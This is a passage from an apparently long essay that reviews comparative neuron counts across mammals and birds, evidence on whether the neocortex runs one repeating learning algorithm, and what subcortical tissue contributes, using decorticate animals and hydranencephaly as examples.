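|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10 times | 10 times |
| Cortical mass | 10^1.087 ≈ 12 times | 10^1.688 ≈ 49 times |
| Tissue per neuron | 1.2 times | 4.9 times |

The extra tissue consists mainly of larger neurons, including all their branches, and the accompanying glia. Glia and other non-neuronal cells have about the same density in every species, so when a gram of cortex contains fewer neurons, each neuron must take up more room.

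The cortex of a mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, is about as dense with neurons as that of other mammals its size. Primates have a denser cortex than other mammals only in species where the cortex is larger. Monkeys have 3 to 5 times as many cortical neurons as rodents or hoofed animals with a cortex of similar mass. The primary visual cortex is unusually dense and contains about a third of a monkey's cortical neurons, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that this could add only around 30%, far too little to explain the difference.

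The exponents are uncertain, but the ranges for primates and for rodents and rabbits don't overlap. In the 2011 data, the 95% confidence interval for primates was 0.92 to 1.25, so ten times the neurons could mean 8 to 18 times the mass. For rodents and rabbits it was 1.48 to 1.92, or 30 to 83 times the mass.

The equation for rodents and rabbits implies that a cortex with the human number of neurons would weigh about 39 kilograms. That figure is rough, since the same equation overestimates the mass of an elephant's cortex, giving 6.4 kilograms instead of the actual 2.8. The primate equation underestimates the mass of the human cortex, giving 0.7 kilograms instead of 1.2. Even so, no plausible error would let a rodent-style cortex with 16 billion neurons fit inside a human skull.

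The rule also explains why brain mass is a misleading guide to neuron count across groups. A capybara and a rhesus monkey both have brains of 70 to 80 grams, and a cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams. In each pair, the primate probably has far more neurons.

### The African elephant

An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, so it offers a way to separate size from neuron count. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, an excerpt from her book, Herculano-Houzel describes what she expected before counting. She had worked out how many neurons the elephant would have if its brain followed the rodent rules, and how many if it followed the primate ones. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, then counted the neurons of one adult male:

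| Neurons, billions | Rodent rules | Primate rules | Elephant, counted | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 3 | 62 | 5.6 | 16.3 |
| Cerebellum | 21 | 159 | 250.7 | 69.0 |

The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, and 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex made up 62% of the brain's mass but had 2% of its neurons. It weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had about a third as many neurons. It had about 10,800 neurons under each square millimetre of its surface, compared with 80,000 in humans.

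The cortex was much closer to the rodent prediction, and it fits the rule for the elephant's smaller relatives, such as hyraxes and elephant shrews. The cerebellum fits neither prediction. It has 45 neurons for each one in the cortex, more than ten times the usual ratio. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk, or the very low-pitched sounds that elephants use to communicate. They reason that if these neurons worked with the cortex, the cortex should have grown to match. Anatomists would need to trace the elephant's neural connections to check this.

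In the African elephant, the brain outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum had 0.74 billion neurons, almost the same as in humans, although it weighed nearly five times as much. This suggests that a larger body doesn't necessarily need more subcortical neurons to run it.

### Whales and dolphins

Whales are a harder case because neuron counts don't match predictions. Kazu and colleagues studied whales' closest living relatives on land, the hoofed mammals, whose cortex follows the same rule as that of rodents and elephants. They predict that if whales follow the rule too, even the largest whale cortices should have fewer neurons than a human's.

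The pilot whale shows the size of the disagreement. Mahon puts the largest dolphin brains at about 2,900 grams, and pilot whales belong to the dolphin family. Cortex makes up 73% of a pilot whale's brain, or at most about 2,100 grams. Scaling up from the giraffe, which has 1.67 billion neurons in 390 grams of cortex, gives

1.67 × (2,100/390)^(1/1.69) ≈ 4.5 billion neurons.

But Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used stereology to estimate that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons (*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, 2014). That is eight times the prediction and more than twice the human figure of 16.3 billion.

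Some of that lead over humans comes from the counting method. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* gives a range of 16 to 26 billion neurons for the human cortex, with stereology producing the higher values. If both species were counted by stereology, the pilot whale would have about one and a half times as many as a human. But the method can't explain an eightfold gap between the whale's count and the prediction. Either the rule breaks down in whales, much as it does in primates, or stereology's small samples weren't representative of such a large cortex.

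A count normally deserves more weight than an extrapolation, particularly one based on a single juvenile giraffe. Still, not all whales have such high numbers. An earlier stereological study estimated that the minke whale's neocortex has about 13 billion neurons, well below the human average by the same method. A good way to settle the question would be to dissolve a pilot whale's cortex and count the nuclei, as researchers have already done with an elephant's.

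### Whether the parts of the brain grow together

The cortex might have expanded because selection favoured a larger cortex, or because it expands automatically when the whole brain does. Finlay and Darlington argued for the second explanation in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995). They analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores and found that a single nonlinear function of total brain size predicted the size of most brain parts very well. The main exception was the olfactory system.

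One proposed explanation for the neocortex's larger share of larger brains is the order in which a developing brain makes its neurons. This order is similar across mammals, and the parts whose neurons form last grow the most as brains get larger. Suppose the cells that produce neurons double at regular intervals, and one region has time for 4 doublings while another has time for 10. If development lasts 50% longer, the regions have time for 6 and 15 doublings. The early region ends up 4 times as large as it would have been, and the late one 32 times. Because the neocortex forms late, a general enlargement of the brain would enlarge it disproportionately, even if only the growth of some other part was useful.

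In *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals* (2000), Barton and Harvey found evidence that parts of the brain can also change independently. They reported that primates have about five times as much neocortex as insectivores, even after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that parts with strong anatomical and functional links had evolved together, separately from changes in other parts.

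Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001) replied in *Developmental structure in brain evolution* with a further analysis of the 131 species. For 9 of 11 brain structures, the tendency to grow together mattered more than an animal's taxonomic group or body size.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Mammalian brains vary about 100,000-fold in mass, so one curve can fit nearly all of them well and still miss a particular group by a factor of five. A fivefold error is small on a graph covering that whole range, but large when trying to explain why monkeys differ from hedgehogs.

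Neuron counts give some support to both coordinated and separate change in the parts of the brain. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that when neurons are larger in one part of the brain, they tend to be larger in the others, which looks like coordinated change. But primates and hoofed mammals separately acquired more cortical and cerebellar neurons for each neuron in the rest of the brain. Barton and Harvey would predict this joint growth, because the cortex and cerebellum are extensively connected. The elephant is an exception, since its cerebellum gained neurons largely independently of the cortex. *Brain shapes of large-bodied, flightless ratites*, a study of ostriches and their relatives, also cites evidence for both patterns within the same lineages.

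Humans are less unusual than their 80% neocortex share suggests. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* found that humans have far more neocortex than expected for a primate of their body mass. But when the researchers predicted neocortex size from the size of the rest of the brain, they detected no special shift on the human branch. The main difference separated monkeys and apes, including humans, from lemurs and their relatives.

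The large size of the human prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, may also follow from overall brain size. Walløe and colleagues report that this region makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. But Mahon cites work showing that an ape with a brain as large as a human's would be expected to have roughly as much frontal cortex.

If Finlay and Darlington are right, the size of the human neocortex is weak evidence that intelligence depends on it more than on any other part of the brain, because it would have grown anyway. Barton and Harvey's account gives a stronger reason to single out the neocortex, but the same reasoning applies to whatever grew with it, which in primates includes the cerebellum.

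### Birds

Birds and mammals last shared a common ancestor about 320 million years ago, before the six-layered neocortex existed. Both have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, but a bird's consists mostly of clusters of neurons instead of a layered sheet. For much of the twentieth century, anatomists thought nearly all of a bird's forebrain corresponded to the mammalian striatum, and many expected birds' behaviour to be mostly instinctive.

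The behaviour of some birds is hard to reconcile with that. Crows bend wire into tools and store them for later. An African grey parrot named Alex learned to use words for objects. Nautilus also describes magpies that hide food while other birds are watching, then move it once the onlookers have gone.

In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues showed that birds such as ravens and macaws have more neurons than their small brains suggest. The team, which included Herculano-Houzel, counted neurons in 28 species using the same method she had used on mammals. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has 2.2 billion neurons, 1.2 billion of them in the pallium. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and has 3.1 billion, with 1.9 billion in the pallium. The macaw has more neurons in its pallium than the giraffe has in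 its cortex, although the giraffe's cortex is nearly twenty times as heavy as the macaw's entire brain.

The macaw's neurons are also divided differently from those of most mammals. More than half are in the pallium, so the cerebellum must have fewer neurons than the pallium. Mammals commonly have about four cerebellar neurons for each pallial one, but intelligent behaviour evidently doesn't require that ratio.

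Neuron counts don't show how the neurons connect. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) traced these connections in birds in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*. They shone polarised light through thin slices of brain to see the direction of the nerve fibres, and injected tracers that travel along axons. In the sensory areas of the pallium, many fibres cross at right angles. Some link neighbouring clusters of neurons into something like a column, and others run across the columns to areas involved in movement and in combining information. A similar circuit repeats across the sensory areas.

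The mammalian neocortex also has columns, with other connections running along its layers. This resemblance suggests that the two tissues could process information similarly, but circuits with similar anatomy can behave differently, as the lobster's stomach circuit showed on a much smaller scale.

Birds and mammals could have inherited such a circuit from their common ancestor, or they could have evolved it separately. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared their cells:

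- Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, followed development in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent places in the sensory circuits formed at different times and in different regions of the developing brain. The genes active in their excitatory neurons also diverged early. This is the most direct evidence that the circuits evolved separately.
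- Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most inhibitory types were shared, as were excitatory ones in the hippocampus. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had mostly diverged. Two regions of the chicken pallium with different origins had also come to resemble each other, so convergence can happen within a single brain.
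- Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained neural networks to recognise the DNA sequences that switch genes on in each cell type. Inhibitory neurons again matched well. Excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees, and those in one part of the bird pallium were most like the deep layers of the neocortex.

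Together, the studies suggest that birds and mammals inherited many of the same components but assembled them into sensory circuits largely independently. If so, birds would be more informative for someone building an artificial mind, because two different developmental routes would have led to similar abilities. However, the shared inhibitory cells mean that both routes may have relied on something older.

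### What predicts intelligence

Brain size predicts cognitive performance fairly well within some groups. Among primates, it is a better predictor than encephalisation, which is brain size relative to the size expected for the animal's body. Capuchin monkeys are more encephalised than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Encephalisation also depends on arbitrary choices. Researchers calculate the expected brain size by raising body mass to a power, and Mahon reports that they have used powers from about 0.55 to 0.8. For a 70-kilogram human and a 3-kilogram monkey, the choice of power alone can change the ratio between their encephalisation scores by a factor of 2.2.

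A 2014 comparison of self-control included primates, rodents, dog-like carnivores, birds and an Asian elephant. According to Nautilus, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, but the elephant had the largest brain and failed badly. Herculano-Houzel notes that it may not have cared about the food. Ravens are clearer evidence against the idea that brain size is what matters. Their brains weigh 14 grams, yet they did about as well as great apes when Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave them one of the same tasks, which was to reach round a transparent tube instead of grabbing at the food inside.

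The cortex's share of the brain is a poor predictor of intelligence. By this measure, horses rank slightly above chimpanzees, and birds score zero. So the fact that humans have the highest share is no reason to think the other fifth of the brain is dispensable.

Herculano-Houzel proposes that the number of neurons in the cortex best explains differences in cognitive ability between species. Humans have by far the most cortical neurons of the mammals she has counted, and the elephant's relatively low count would explain why its abilities are modest for its size. She also argues that the elephant rules out the number of neurons in the cerebellum as the deciding factor. Cortical and cerebellar counts rise together in most mammals, so comparing those species doesn't reveal which count matters, but the elephant has more than three times as many cerebellar neurons as a human and only a third as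 many cortical neurons.

This evidence has weaknesses. Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognition. By that measure the elephant should outperform humans, so the count refuted one version of her theory while supporting another. She writes that she had also expected humans to have more cortical neurons than elephants. If the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons serve its trunk, they show only that adding neurons to the cerebellum for one purpose doesn't raise general intelligence, not that a mind could do without a cerebellum.

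If the pilot whale really has 37 billion cortical neurons, either it is more intelligent than anyone has been able to show or the number of neurons isn't enough to explain intelligence. Differences between people raise a similar doubt. Among the 94 brains that Pakkenberg and Gundersen examined, the highest count of neocortical neurons was 2.2 times the lowest. That is close to the threefold gap between humans and the elephant, even though all 94 brains came from a species that can talk, read and plan decades ahead.

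Extending the measure to birds means counting pallial neurons instead of cortical ones. This count puts crows and parrots in the range of monkeys, which fits the general pattern. But the raven has fewer pallial neurons than the giraffe, and few people who study animal behaviour would expect a giraffe to be better at making tools or hiding food from rivals. Herculano-Houzel acknowledges that nobody has given enough species the same tests to measure how well the count predicts performance overall, so her ranking of species by cortical neurons still needs testing.

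The number of pallial neurons is therefore the best of these measures, but a rough one. This suggests that a six-layered neocortex isn't necessary for flexible behaviour, because a differently arranged pallium with enough neurons can also produce it. Someone building an emulation could then aim for something that computes like a neocortex instead of copying one. That inference is weaker for human-level intelligence. The macaw has about an eighth as many pallial neurons as a human, and no bird uses anything like human language or mathematics, so a bird's pallium might not work as well as a neocortex if it were scaled up.

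Birds, like every mammal in these comparisons, have a striatum, a thalamus, a hypothalamus, a brainstem and a cerebellum. Evolution has produced intelligent animals without a neocortex, but none with only a pallium, so differences between species can't show whether a neocortex would work alone.

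## Whether the whole neocortex runs one learning algorithm

Building a neocortex from scratch might be much easier than emulating an existing one if the same small circuit repeats throughout it and learns by one rule. An emulation needs the strength of each of roughly 150 trillion synapses. An engineer building from scratch could instead work out the circuit and the rule from a sample, run many copies of the circuit on a computer, and let them learn their connection strengths from experience.

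In a 1978 essay, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made the best-known case for what researchers now call cortical uniformity, the idea that the whole neocortex consists of columns that perform much the same operation. In the 1950s he had found that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex tended to respond to the same kind of touch at about the same place on the body. On this view, one area handles vision and another handles movement mainly because they connect to different things. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who designed early handheld computers, built a theory of intelligence on the idea in his popular books.

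Even if the cortex were uniform, a builder would still have much to specify. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes lists what would have to be innate: rules for changing connections, rules for producing outputs from moment to moment, a large-scale wiring diagram that links the areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns. A machine built from these ingredients would know nothing until it was trained, so it would be a generic mind rather than a copy of a particular person.

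### The circuit that might repeat

Anatomists number the neocortex's six layers from the outer surface inwards. They also divide the sheet into more than 50 areas by their appearance under a microscope. In a simplified account of a sensory area, signals take the following path:

1. Axons from the thalamus bring in signals from the senses, mainly to layer 4.
2. Layer 4 excites layers 2 and 3, whose neurons send signals to other areas of cortex.
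3. Layers 2 and 3 excite layer 5, which sends signals out of the cortex to the striatum, the brainstem and the spinal cord.
4. Layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus and so affects what arrives next.

Layer 1 has few cell bodies and receives much of the feedback from other areas. Inhibitory neurons in every layer limit activity. The layers are only a rough guide to the circuit, because each contains a mixture of cell types. Narayanan, Udvary and Oberlaender (2017), in *Cell Type-Specific Structural Organization of the Six Layers in Rat Barrel Cortex*, describe ten main types of excitatory neuron in the area that processes signals from a rat's whiskers, with several types in each layer.

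"Column" has two meanings in this literature. A minicolumn is a vertical strand of around 100 neurons, about 30 micrometres wide. A larger column contains many minicolumns and is up to about half a millimetre across. The larger columns are easy to see in the whisker area of a rat's cortex, because each whisker has one, but in most of the cortex they have no visible edges.

### Counting neurons under the surface

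If the same circuit repeats across the neocortex, patches of equal surface area might have the same number of neurons beneath them. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, tested this in 11 brains from five species. They cut sections 25 micrometres thick and counted every neuron in strips 30 micrometres wide, from the surface down to the white matter. The table shows average counts for four of the species and three of the six areas.

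| | Motor | Frontal | Primary visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 111 | 112 |
| Cat | 104 | 108 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 112 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 103 | 259 |

Outside the primary visual cortex of primates, nearly all the average counts fell between 102 and 115, even though a human cortex is much thicker than a mouse's. One macaque's visual cortex gave about 170 instead of 270, and the team later discovered that someone had mistakenly cut that animal's sections at 15 micrometres. The low count was then reassuring, because thinner sections should reduce the count by about that much.

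A count of 110 neurons per strip comes to 147,000 under each square millimetre. Rockel and colleagues found that human tissue shrinks by 18% during preparation, but they didn't correct their counts for it. Correcting for this shrinkage in both directions lowers the figure to about 99,000.

Later studies disagree about whether the uniformity is real. Christine Collins and colleagues flattened the cortex of several primates, cut it into pieces and dissolved each piece to count its neurons. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, reanalysed these data, including 141 pieces from one baboon. The number of neurons under a given area of surface varied about fivefold and rose steadily from the front of the brain to the back. Cortical thickness varied only about twofold, because the neurons at the back are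 packed more tightly. Cahalane and colleagues concluded that Collins's data "surely provides closure on this matter".

A year later, Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the 1980 study with modern stereology and confirmed its result.

Sampling may explain much of the conflict. Rockel and colleagues counted at six sites, only one of them in the frontal cortex, so they could easily have missed a gradient. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut one hemisphere of a woman's brain into 101 slices and found a gradient there too, from about 20,000 neurons per square millimetre at the front to over 90,000 in the primary visual cortex. Their totals are too low because some tissue stuck to the blade, but that should have affected all the slices about equally. The gradient remained when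 they left out the back of the brain.

The number of neurons under a given area of cortex also differs between species. *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2008) had already challenged the 1980 result. In the later elephant study, the squirrel monkey has 123,000 neurons per square millimetre, more than ten times as many as the elephant. The studies that sampled widely are more convincing on this point, so the number probably isn't constant.

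*Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* found that an area's share of neurons follows its volume closely but its surface area only loosely. The visual areas were the exception. This makes it harder to infer the general circuit from the MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex.

Neuron counts are weak evidence about algorithms. Engineers use the same rule to train wide and narrow layers in artificial networks, and two circuits with equal numbers of neurons can do different things. A constant count across the neocortex would have made a repeating circuit more plausible, but variation doesn't rule out a common learning algorithm.

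### Ferrets with rewired brains

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested the idea more directly by sending signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. In ferrets one day old, surgeons destroyed a midbrain structure that receives many of the fibres from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex through its usual connections. At that age the axons from the thalamus hadn't yet entered the cortex, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input from the beginning.

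A normal auditory cortex has a map of sound frequency, which varies along one dimension. The rewired cortex instead developed a two-dimensional map of the retina, according to *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*.

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) compared the rewired auditory cortex with a normal visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons usually prefer edges at similar angles. They showed striped patterns to adult ferrets, imaged cortical activity and recorded from single cells. Cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex. They also formed a map of preferred angles, but a less orderly one. At some points in such a map, all the angles meet like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired cortex had 1.1 of these points per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the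 visual cortex.

The wiring within the cortex had changed too. A tracer injected at one spot in a normal auditory cortex labelled about 4 patches of connected cells. In both the rewired cortex and the visual cortex it labelled about 12, though the patches in the rewired cortex tended to be larger.

These ferrets could also use the rewired cortex to see. *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (Mind Hacks, 2006) describes a test in which researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go one way when the normal side received a flash of light and the other way when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets responded as they did to light. They should have responded as they did to a sound if the auditory cortex always produced something like hearing. The ferrets did see less sharply through the rewired pathway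 than through a normal one.

This is the best evidence for uniformity, because a piece of cortex that evolved to process sound learned to process images in much the same way as visual cortex does. Anna Roe, who worked on the early experiments, says in *On curiosity, neuroscience, and building interdisciplinary bridges* that they made her think cortical columns are "ubiquitous and adaptable". But the map never became as orderly as a normal one, and Sharma and colleagues take the differences as a sign that something in the auditory cortex limits how much input can change it. Auditory and visual cortex are also fairly similar already, since both receive their main input from the senses through the thalamus. The result is much weaker evidence about the frontal areas that people use for planning.

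### Visual cortex in people born blind

Brain scans show that the visual cortex of people blind from birth is active when they read Braille, listen to complex sounds or process language. Activity alone doesn't show that they need it for these tasks. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022, *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*) studied a man with very poor sight whose visual cortex responded to Braille, and found that he didn't depend on those regions to tell the characters apart.

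Researchers have therefore looked for cases where disrupting the visual cortex impairs a skill. Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disrupt the tissue beneath. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that such pulses at the back of the head impair Braille reading, sound localisation and verbal memory in people who became blind early, but don't affect sighted people's performance. It also describes an expert Braille reader, blind from an early age, who completely lost the ability to read it after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

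*Against cortical reorganisation* disputes the idea that the visual cortex takes on new work in these cases. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex doubled Braille errors, a larger effect than pulses over the hand's touch area had. That would be strange if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. The pulses also affect regions beyond their target, and in another experiment they disrupted the processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had nothing to do with touch.

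A second objection is that most of the unusual activity occurs in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. *Editorial Special Issue* describes sighted adults who took a nine-month Braille course and began to use part of their visual cortex when reading by touch. Magnetic pulses to that area made their reading less accurate. Such a change in adulthood suggests that the connections already existed.

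These areas also tend to keep their usual function. A region that responds to the sight of bodies in most people responds to the feel of hand shapes in people born blind, and one that detects visual motion responds to moving sounds and touches. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes a theory that explains this, in which each area performs a fixed function on input from any sense.

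Similarly, when early brain damage destroys the language areas on the left side of a child's brain, language usually moves to the mirror-image areas on the right. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that those areas had some capacity for language all along. If any piece of cortex could do any task equally well, we might expect language to turn up in more varied places.

Such findings count against the idea that areas of cortex are interchangeable, but Mountcastle claimed that areas differ because of what they connect to. Blindness removes one source of input and leaves most long-range connections in place. An area might keep its function because its internal circuit suits that function, or because it still exchanges signals with the same regions. Studies of blind people can't easily separate these explanations.

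### Different algorithms or different settings

Cortical areas differ in their layers and in the structure of their neurons, as well as in how many neurons they have. Layer 4 is thick in the primary visual cortex and hard to make out in the motor cortex. *A predictive model of the cat cortical connectome* sorts the areas of a cat's cortex into five types by how distinct their layers are. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that in monkeys, the dendrites of certain pyramidal cells are small and simple in the primary visual cortex and become larger, more branched and richer in synapses in areas further forward. It concludes that recent work doesn't support a standard minicolumn.

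The genetic evidence is mixed. Several genes are active in the same layers across many areas in both monkeys and mice, but *Analysis of Area-Specific Expression Patterns of RORbeta, ER81 and Nurr1 mRNAs* notes that their patterns also vary between areas. When researchers at the Allen Institute sorted mouse neurons by gene activity in 2018, they found most inhibitory types in both the visual cortex and a frontal motor area, but most excitatory types in only one of the two.

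Byrnes accepts that neocortical areas differ but thinks they run one algorithm with different settings, called hyperparameters in machine learning. His earlier essay, *My computational framework for the brain*, gives the example of a brain that has twice met the sequence A, B, C and now meets A, B. Whether it should expect C depends on how regular that part of the world is, so the best setting for low-level vision may be wrong for controlling muscles. Areas could also learn to predict different signals, and receive different reward signals, while changing their synapses by the same rule.

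Byrnes also points to the older parts of the cerebral cortex, some of which have only three layers. Areas of intermediate structure lie between them and the six-layered neocortex. A neural network can keep working as an engineer gradually shrinks some of its parts, but a program that sorts lists can't turn by small steps into one that solves logic puzzles and still be useful at every step. Byrnes therefore thinks that three-layered and six-layered cortex are versions of one algorithm. This is suggestive, but an area with an intermediate structure might instead do a bit of two different jobs.

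The gradient that Cahalane and colleagues found could fit either view. Towards the front of the brain there are fewer neurons under each patch of surface, but they have larger cell bodies and probably more connections. The researchers compare the cortex to a staircase and suggest that each step forward compresses information further. They think a neuron's position matters for the kind of computation it does, but Byrnes could call position another setting of the same algorithm.

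His reply risks being compatible with any difference between areas, but he gives it some content by predicting that a researcher who thoroughly understood one area of neocortex would be "well on their way" to understanding any other. Nobody yet understands any area that well, so the prediction is hard to test. For a builder, uniformity would save an enormous amount of work if each area needs only a few settings, but if each needs thousands that can only be found by measurement, the project starts to look like emulation again.

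### The missing rule

To build a cortex from a repeating circuit, an engineer would need to know how each type of synapse changes, what signal triggers the change, and how columns combine their results. Nobody has stated these rules in full.

Byrnes outlines what the neocortex does but leaves open how neurons do it. He says it searches for a set of small models that together predict its inputs, favouring those that have predicted well and those that predict more reward. The models can combine; for example, the models for "purple" and "jar" can form a model of a purple jar. He also says that connections carrying predictions outnumber those carrying incoming signals by about ten to one, and that he doesn't understand why.

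Theories that stay closer to the anatomy have a narrower scope. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* covers only the sensory cortex, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex computes differently. It attributes differences in layer thickness to how much work each layer has to do, but it has no good explanation for why the way neurons' activity fluctuates together in each layer differs from region to region.

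Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory has come closest to a working program. Hawkins proposes that every column learns models of whole objects through movement, whereas many accounts of vision treat a column as a detector of some small feature, such as an edge, and leave whole objects to later areas. As a fingertip moves over a cup, for example, a column would combine what the finger feels with where the finger is on the cup. Thousands of columns would each identify the object separately and then settle on a shared answer. The theory draws support from evidence that columns throughout the cortex, including those in sensory areas, send signals to regions that control movement.

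*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first software built on the theory. Its basic unit, the learning module, reproduces what Hawkins thinks a column does, without modelling the column's neurons or layers. Each module receives input from a sensor, builds models of objects and outputs a suggested next movement for the sensor. All modules exchange messages in a common format, so a module for touch can work with one for vision.

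*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports the first quantitative tests of Monty, which had to recognise three-dimensional household objects and work out their orientation. The tests show that a system of this kind can learn the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them. This is a small part of what a neocortex does, and Monty's developers describe the system as a simple, first-generation version. They expect the same principles to extend to any sense and to abstract ideas, but recognising household objects is little evidence that those principles will extend to language or planning.

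Monty's success also couldn't show that real columns work this way, because software can recognise objects by many methods. For a more direct test, researchers could record neurons in one area of cortex while an animal learns, fit a rule for how the synapses change, and see whether the same rule, with only a few settings altered, predicts learning in a distant area. A visual area and a frontal one would make a good pair, since the case for uniformity is weakest at the front of the brain.

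## What subcortical tissue and the cerebellum contribute

An engineer who knew the neocortex's learning rule would still have to decide what to connect the neocortex to. In a living brain, the neocortex receives most of its sensory signals through the thalamus, and cells in the brainstem keep it awake. Neuroscientists have long studied what a part of the brain contributes by observing animals and people who lack it. Most of this evidence comes from brains that lost their cortex, so it shows what the other tissue can do alone. Someone who wants to copy only the neocortex needs to know what it can do without that tissue, but no animal has ever lived with only a neocortex.

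### Rats and cats without a cortex

Rats can lose their whole cerebral cortex and still look normal to a casual observer. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews the experiments that show this, relying mainly on a 1990 survey by Ian Whishaw. After recovering from surgery, these rats climb, swim, groom, play, eat and defend themselves. They sleep in normal postures and can mate with intact rats. Females that lose their cortex soon after birth can later raise pups, though less well than intact rats.

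Decorticate animals can also learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment in which Oakley removed 98.8% of the neocortex from one group of rats, then trained them and a group of normal rats to use a two-choice apparatus for food. Both groups needed a similar number of trials to complete the preliminary training. *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy* (Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell, 1976) reports that cats without a cortex could feed and groom themselves and find their way around by sight and touch. Two of the cats learned to choose between visual patterns in a maze.

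The animals' deficits show up in harder tasks. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, a forum essay based on Whishaw's survey, reports that they don't hoard food and can't reason abstractly about locations. They quickly learn to avoid something that gives them shocks, but unlike normal rats they don't bury it in sawdust. Whishaw thought this might be a problem with movement. According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, decorticate rats also often do ordinary things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

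Play shows how the cortex and the rest of the brain may share a task. *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* found no difference between rats without a cortex and normal rats in how they invited others to play. But removing only the parietal cortex, which handles touch, reduced pinning, where one rat ends up on its back during a play fight, by 65%. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw note in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats* that a young rat is pinned only if it defends itself in particular ways. The desire to play evidently doesn't depend on the cortex, though some of the skill does.

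Removing more of the brain has a much greater effect. Grill and Norgren, in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, studied ten rats left with little more than a brainstem. These rats groomed themselves but otherwise moved only when provoked. Decorticate rats are active, so the striatum, thalamus and hypothalamus probably play a large part in initiating movement.

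Grill and Norgren also tested ten rats that had kept the thalamus. These rats reacted to every taste as if it were bitter quinine, while rats with only a brainstem, which had lost more tissue, reacted much like normal rats. Merker cites a similar case involving the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. An animal that loses the visual cortex on one side sees poorly, but damage to the superior colliculus on the other side can partly restore its sight. The first injury had apparently upset a balance between the two sides. So when an ability disappears after an injury, the missing tissue may not have been producing it. An emulation with a part left out could fail in equally misleading ways.

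The animal's age at surgery seems to matter less than expected. Kolb and Whishaw found comparable impairments in rats that lost their cortex in infancy and in adulthood, so the infant brain's ability to reorganise can't explain most of the abilities that survive. Applying the results to people is a bigger problem, because rodents have far fewer cortical neurons relative to subcortical ones than humans do, and human adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually enter a vegetative state.

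### Children with hydranencephaly

The nearest human equivalent is hydranencephaly, in which a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, for example because of a stroke in the womb. Fluid fills the space, while the brainstem and cerebellum can remain intact. The babies may seem normal at first, and doctors sometimes diagnose the condition only after several months, when a child misses developmental milestones. Many die young, but with good care some live for decades.

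Merker joined an online group for the children's families, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the children, aged 10 months to 5 years. He saw them smile, laugh and cry in response to what was happening around them. They responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar people and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some kicked hanging objects to make a noise, or used switches to turn on toys, which suggests that they had learned what their actions would do. An earlier study by Shewmon and colleagues judged four such children to be conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

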